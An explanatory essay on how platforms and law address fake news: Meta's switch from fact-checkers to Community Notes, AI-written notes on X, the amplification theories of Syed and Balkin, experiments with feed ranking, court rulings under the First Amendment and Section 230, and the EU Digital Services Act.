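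The gap is so large mainly because Meta's software can copy a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of a false post, while every copy needs its own note and vote. Meta says it now adds notes to twice as many American posts a day as it used to label. Since notes average about 240 a day, the old programme would have labelled only about 120 American posts a day, compared with some 135,000 a day in the European Union. Meta's comparison therefore probably leaves out the automatic copies.

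In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) tested more directly whether notes reach posts known to be false, by checking Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

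The November 2026 midterm elections were the first nationwide vote since the change. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the vote. About a quarter were about American politics, and some corrected claims by politicians. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

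Outsiders can't yet judge the programme properly. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would publish data comparable to X's, including the ratings for each note, but by November it offered only a page of notes from the previous 24 hours. Meta has begun testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries. During the test, notes will stay hidden and fact-checking will continue. Mündges complains that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

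### From an encyclopedia to a feed

X and Facebook had the same legal immunity as Wikipedia for years without developing anything like its system of correction. So immunity isn't enough to produce such a system, though volunteers may need it to run a site, as Rogers argued.

Wikipedia has one article on a subject, so a correction reaches everyone who reads it afterwards. A volunteer can make that correction immediately, without asking anyone, and others can reverse it if it is wrong. On X and Facebook, a false claim may appear in thousands of separate posts, most people see each post in its first hours, and a volunteer has to win agreement before the correction appears. Wikipedia's editors also have a way to settle arguments because they agree that an encyclopedia should be neutral and cite reliable sources, while people who post about politics have not agreed on any such standards.

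The volunteers on X and Meta don't have the ownership that Rogers thought essential either. They write and rate notes, but the companies decide how much agreement a note needs to be published and what happens to a post that gets one. Most contributors rarely see their work published. Meta's figures come to about one published note for every 28 contributors, and Mündges suspects that people whose notes never appear will lose interest.

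Mündges reports, from a count by the publication Indicator, that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) presents AI writing as an addition to human work, because people's ratings still decide which notes appear. It also treats the raters' attention as the scarce resource. AI can produce drafts much faster, but people from both sides still have to read them and agree.

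Wikipedia and Community Notes both rely on software, but they differ in who controls it. Rogers used ClueBot NG as an example of what volunteers invent when they run the system themselves. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. DiResta, who has supported the idea of Community Notes since 2022, built an independent AI writer to correct election rumours.

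Platforms could narrow some of these gaps. They could attach an approved note to every copy of a post, as Meta did with fact-checkers' labels. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network told the Oversight Board that certified fact-checkers should have a "fast lane", with their notes perhaps appearing automatically or their ratings counting for more. This would speed up corrections, but readers could no longer assume that people on both sides had agreed to them.

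## Changing what platforms amplify

Labels and notes deal with one story or post at a time, which Syed thought in 2017 was the wrong place to start. Tabloids had always printed stories about alien babies and Elvis sightings, and few people had considered them a threat to democracy. People now worried about how quickly deliberate falsehoods spread and how well they persuaded, so Syed looked at the whole system that carries a story to its readers.

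### Five features of online speech

The first feature is filters, which people need because there is far too much online for anyone to read. Search terms are one kind. Someone who searches for "Obama birthplace" gets very different results from someone who searches for "Obama birth certificate fake". Algorithms, a less visible kind, record what a person clicks on and supply more of it to hold their attention, so reading one false article about Hillary Clinton's health brings more like it.

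Syed thought these algorithms also pull people towards extremes. In the example given, a BuzzFeed reporter followed the Republican National Convention's page from a new Facebook profile, and Facebook then suggested white power memes and an article from a neo-Nazi site. But one reporter's test profile doesn't show what happened to ordinary users.

Platforms also make it easy for people to find communities that share a belief nobody they know holds, such as the belief that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. These communities sometimes notice real events that newspapers neglect, such as the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. They also decide for themselves what counts as evidence, so a trusted member who explains away Obama's birth certificate may persuade them more than a television presenter who shows it.

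Speed matters because platforms make sharing almost effortless. Syed cited a finding that nearly 60% of people share links without reading the article, often to show which side they are on. Propagandists can post dozens of memes, see which ones spread and drop the rest. Testing messages this way would once have required slow and costly focus groups. Corrections travel more slowly because people who want to believe a story are less interested in seeing it debunked.

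Fake news is profitable because advertisers pay by the click whether or not an article is true, and an invented article costs almost nothing to produce. This is why teenagers in Macedonia wrote false stories about the American election.

The remaining feature, amplification, is the increase in a message's reach through ranking, recommendation, sharing or press coverage. Syed used the murder of Seth Rich, a Democratic National Committee employee, to describe its two stages. The police in Washington believed Rich had died in a failed robbery. WikiLeaks hinted that he had leaked documents to it, but few people noticed. The first stage came later, when a local television station reported that a private investigator was looking into the supposed link, and users of 4chan, 8chan and Reddit began their own investigations.

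In the second stage, the amount of discussion itself became news. Well-known Twitter users passed the theory to hundreds of thousands of followers under the hashtag #SethRich. Fox News then covered it, followed by Breitbart and the Drudge Report, which supply material to hundreds of smaller sites. By then a person might have heard the story on the radio, from a colleague, on Facebook and in an evening news report debunking it. People tend to rate familiar statements as more accurate, so even the debunking could have made the theory more believable.

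The example also shows how little platforms control. A television station prompted the discussion on forums, and a cable network gave the theory its largest audience. Even if Facebook had demoted every post about Rich, Fox News would still have reached millions of viewers. However, the topic's apparent popularity drew the broadcasters in, and platforms could have made it look less popular.

By October 2017 the companies were working on several of these features. Facebook ranked links lower when suspected spammers shared them aggressively, and it showed related articles beside a story to make people think before sharing it. YouTube stopped recommending some flagged videos with extreme religious or supremacist content. Google and Facebook barred fake news sites from their advertising programmes, though this doesn't deter propagandists who don't need the money.

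### Why Syed wanted a new theory

Syed thought the companies had no clear idea why they were making these changes. They had borrowed from three theories of free speech, all of which Syed found inadequate.

The best-known theory is the "marketplace of ideas", in which true ideas defeat false ones through open competition. This requires people to encounter competing ideas, but online they can avoid them or miss them among everything else. The theory also overlooks differences in power. In Saudi Arabia, organised groups have buried tweets critical of the regime under unrelated posts and hashtags, so hardly anyone saw them even though nobody stopped the critics from posting.

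Under the autonomy theory, speech is valuable because it lets people express themselves. The theory protects speakers and largely leaves out listeners, so fake news might not count as a problem at all. The collectivist theory includes listeners because it bases the value of speech on its role in democratic debate. It once supported rules that required American broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. Syed preferred its focus on the whole system but objected that much of the internet consists of jokes and songs, not politics. That objection is weaker for fake news, since the stories that caused alarm in 2016 were political.

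Syed wanted platforms to look at the whole system, but the essay also warns against letting them control it alone. Facebook could, for example, encourage only one party's supporters to vote, and the First Amendment might protect it from liability. Public outcry was the only real check, and outsiders often couldn't see what a platform was doing. Doing nothing was no better, because organised groups were already manipulating the system.

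Syed proposed starting from "democratic culture", an idea from the Yale law professor Jack Balkin. Its test of a system is whether ordinary people can take a meaningful part in making and distributing culture, not only in politics. Syed wanted to add more data from the platforms and research on how people come to believe things. The proposal outlines how to build a theory but doesn't specify how far platforms should demote false stories.

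### Balkin's three-sided model

Balkin, who founded the Information Society Project, gave a fuller answer to the problem of private power in *The Pluralist Model of Speech Regulation*. The paper describes how governments, which used to regulate their citizens' speech directly, now also press the companies that carry it to regulate it for them. Those companies make and enforce their own rules, while users and campaign groups push them in different directions.

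Balkin's two main examples of this struggle are fake news and the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask search engines to remove some results about them. The model fits the events of 2017 well. American officials could not simply ban false stories, but politicians and journalists could press Facebook to act, and conservatives could press it to stop.

Balkin argued that companies that govern speech owe their users some of what governments owe citizens. He said they should publish their rules, apply them consistently, explain their decisions and hear complaints fairly. Some should also act as "information fiduciaries", obliged to deal with users in good faith and not manipulate them. For ranking, this could mean telling a publisher why its stories had lost reach and offering an appeal, though it would not settle which stories should lose reach.

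The full article, Balkin (2018), grew out of a lecture in California on 15 March 2017, eight days after the Yale panel. Balkin's later *Free Speech Is a Triangle* cites the workshop's report, dated 2017 and credited to the two Yale centres, in a footnote about concern over fake news spreading on social media. That citation doesn't show that the three-sided model came from the workshop, and Syed's essay doesn't mention the workshop.

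### Experiments with the feed

Researchers have since changed what people see on platforms and measured the effects. The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election, in cooperation with Meta, and their results were published in 2023. Each experiment ran for about three months and included more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users.

One study replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's ranking had apparently been reducing exposure to some of that material, so turning off a ranking algorithm can increase exposure to unreliable news.

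Another experiment removed reshared posts. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. A third experiment cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change made people's opinions detectably less polarised, as *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, also reports. The third experiment also did not detectably change belief in false claims.

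These results suggest that a few months of different ranking will not change what most people believe, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of changing the ranking for everyone. As the review points out, a new algorithm also alters how people interact. In these experiments, a participant's friends kept their old feeds and could keep sharing and discussing the same stories. If a platform demoted a false story for all its users, fewer people would pass it on and a broadcaster might never notice it. Meta also made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the comparison group's feeds were not entirely normal.

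An experiment on X suggests another reason for the null results. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users to the algorithmic feed made some of their political opinions more conservative, but switching others off it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Turning off an algorithm after years of use may therefore reveal little about its effects during those years.

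The largest recent test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), compared five alternative ranking systems instead of removing the existing one. It drew on surveys and platform activity records from 9,386 adult social media users recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the systems were designed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth, Add News, was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news.

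The new rankings reduced polarisation and had significant effects on users' positive experiences and the time they spent active. According to the paper's title, the reduction came "without sacrificing engagement", which matters because the profit incentive Syed describes is a reason to expect platforms to resist such changes. News knowledge did not change significantly, and people who dislike the other party less do not necessarily believe fewer false stories.

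Suggestions about whom to follow have had mixed results. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudges did not change the follow networks of people who followed sources of misinformation. But Braghieri and colleagues improved the selection of pages people followed on Facebook by putting reliability ratings beside one-click buttons. So changing exposure is possible, at least among willing participants, but there is little evidence yet that it corrects false beliefs.

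### Is ranking protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to order such changes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate and present users' posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects platforms when they select and arrange other people's speech by their own standards, as in Facebook's News Feed. The Court did not finally decide whether the laws were valid and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not analysed the challenges properly.

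A footnote left open how to treat algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards. In *TikTok After Moody*, Zhao argues that TikTok's recommendations are of this kind. According to the Illinois attorney general, the software learns only from records of what users watch, like and share, ignores a video's subject, and is designed only to keep people engaged. Zhao therefore concludes that the software does not express any view of TikTok's.

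Balkin disagrees, because people chose to make the software pursue engagement. Zhao replies that this reasoning would protect even a chronological feed, whose designer could also say it was meant to be useful. Zhao quotes other scholars who think almost no real algorithm fits the footnote, since all platforms moderate. The argument also depends on the facts alleged in the Illinois complaint, which a court has to accept at an early stage but TikTok can contest later.

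At least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to have such cases dismissed. Some judges relied on the footnote, while others said the cases concerned addictive design or misleading statements, not speech. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the judge compared the feeds to a mirror of users' interests. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the Ninth Circuit appeals court had already rejected a broader challenge because the industry had not shown how the law burdened companies' expression. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief supporting that outcome. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the companies appealed against the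 August ruling and that California replied in October.

A platform is probably legally free to demote false stories or rank accredited sources higher, because it is applying its own standards. A law ordering it to demote false stories would regulate speech by content and face the strict scrutiny described earlier. Legislators have more room to pass limits on engagement-based ranking that apply to all posts, whatever their subject.

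### Does Section 230 cover recommendations?

Section 230 covers what users post, not a platform's own speech. In August 2024 the Third Circuit appeals court applied this distinction in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a suit brought by the mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a dangerous challenge to her. Claims Journal's *TikTok Must Face Lawsuit Over 10-Year-Old Girl's Death, Court Rules* (2024) reports that the court let the suit continue and that Judge Shwartz acknowledged departing from earlier rulings.

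The court reasoned from *Moody* that if arranging other people's posts is a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, disagrees, arguing that the constitutional right to arrange posts does not turn each post into the platform's speech under the statute. Similarly, a newspaper uses its own judgement when it selects readers' letters, but the letters still belong to their writers.

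The reasoning in *Anderson* could also discourage platforms from acting against false news. A company that demotes false stories by its own standards makes its feed look more like its own speech and so risks losing its immunity, while one that ranks purely by engagement might keep it. Huddleston warns of a "new moderator's dilemma" in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*. The original dilemma came before Section 230, when an online service that moderated its users could face more liability than one that did nothing.

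Engagement-based ranking may not be immune from liability either. A New Mexico court held in August 2026 that Section 230 does not protect Meta's algorithms and engagement features. A Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube liable that March for designs that harmed a child's mental health, and the judge later rejected their Section 230 defence. In April, two Ninth Circuit judges wrote in *Doe v. Meta* that courts should read the immunity more narrowly.

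The Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covered Google's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* reports that the Court also refused to hear a suit claiming that Facebook's algorithms helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. In August 2026 Meta asked the Court to decide whether Section 230 and the First Amendment protect decisions about how to publish users' posts (Meta, 2026). It filed another petition that month after losing in Massachusetts, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026).

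The ruling closest to the subject of fake news came on 23 November 2026, when New York's highest court decided by four votes to three against survivors and relatives suing social media platforms over a 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The white gunman had killed ten Black people after absorbing racist conspiracy theories online. WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports that the survivors and relatives accused the platforms of promoting extreme content and helping to radicalise him.

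Goldman reports in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that a lower court dismissed the claims in 2025 under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. New York's highest court rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit for a different reason, holding that the murders were not a foreseeable result of how the companies designed their platforms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the court limited this conclusion to unusual facts, because the supposedly addictive features had harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs directly. The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230 because the complaints did not identify any addictive features on those services.

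A voter misled by a recommended story would have an even harder case, because most fake news gives readers no grounds to sue, and narrowing Section 230 would not create any.

### The European approach

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives special duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and enforcing those duties does not require an injured person to sue. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to public debate, elections and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists changes to recommendation systems among these steps. Platforms must also submit to independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual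 turnover.

The Act does not make false news illegal or tell a platform which stories to demote. A platform might, for example, find that its recommendations spread election rumours quickly, slow the sharing of all new political posts, and then report whether that worked. This approach is close to what Syed wanted because it addresses the distribution system and gives outsiders some way to check it. It is also what Balkin calls "new school" regulation, in which a government acts on speech through the companies. A platform may demote lawful posts to avoid the risk of a large fine.

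The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over whether Community Notes did enough against information manipulation. A year later it began investigating whether TikTok had properly dealt with the risk of people manipulating its recommendations during Romania's presidential election, which the country's constitutional court had annulled. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The fine was for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data, not for how X ranks posts.
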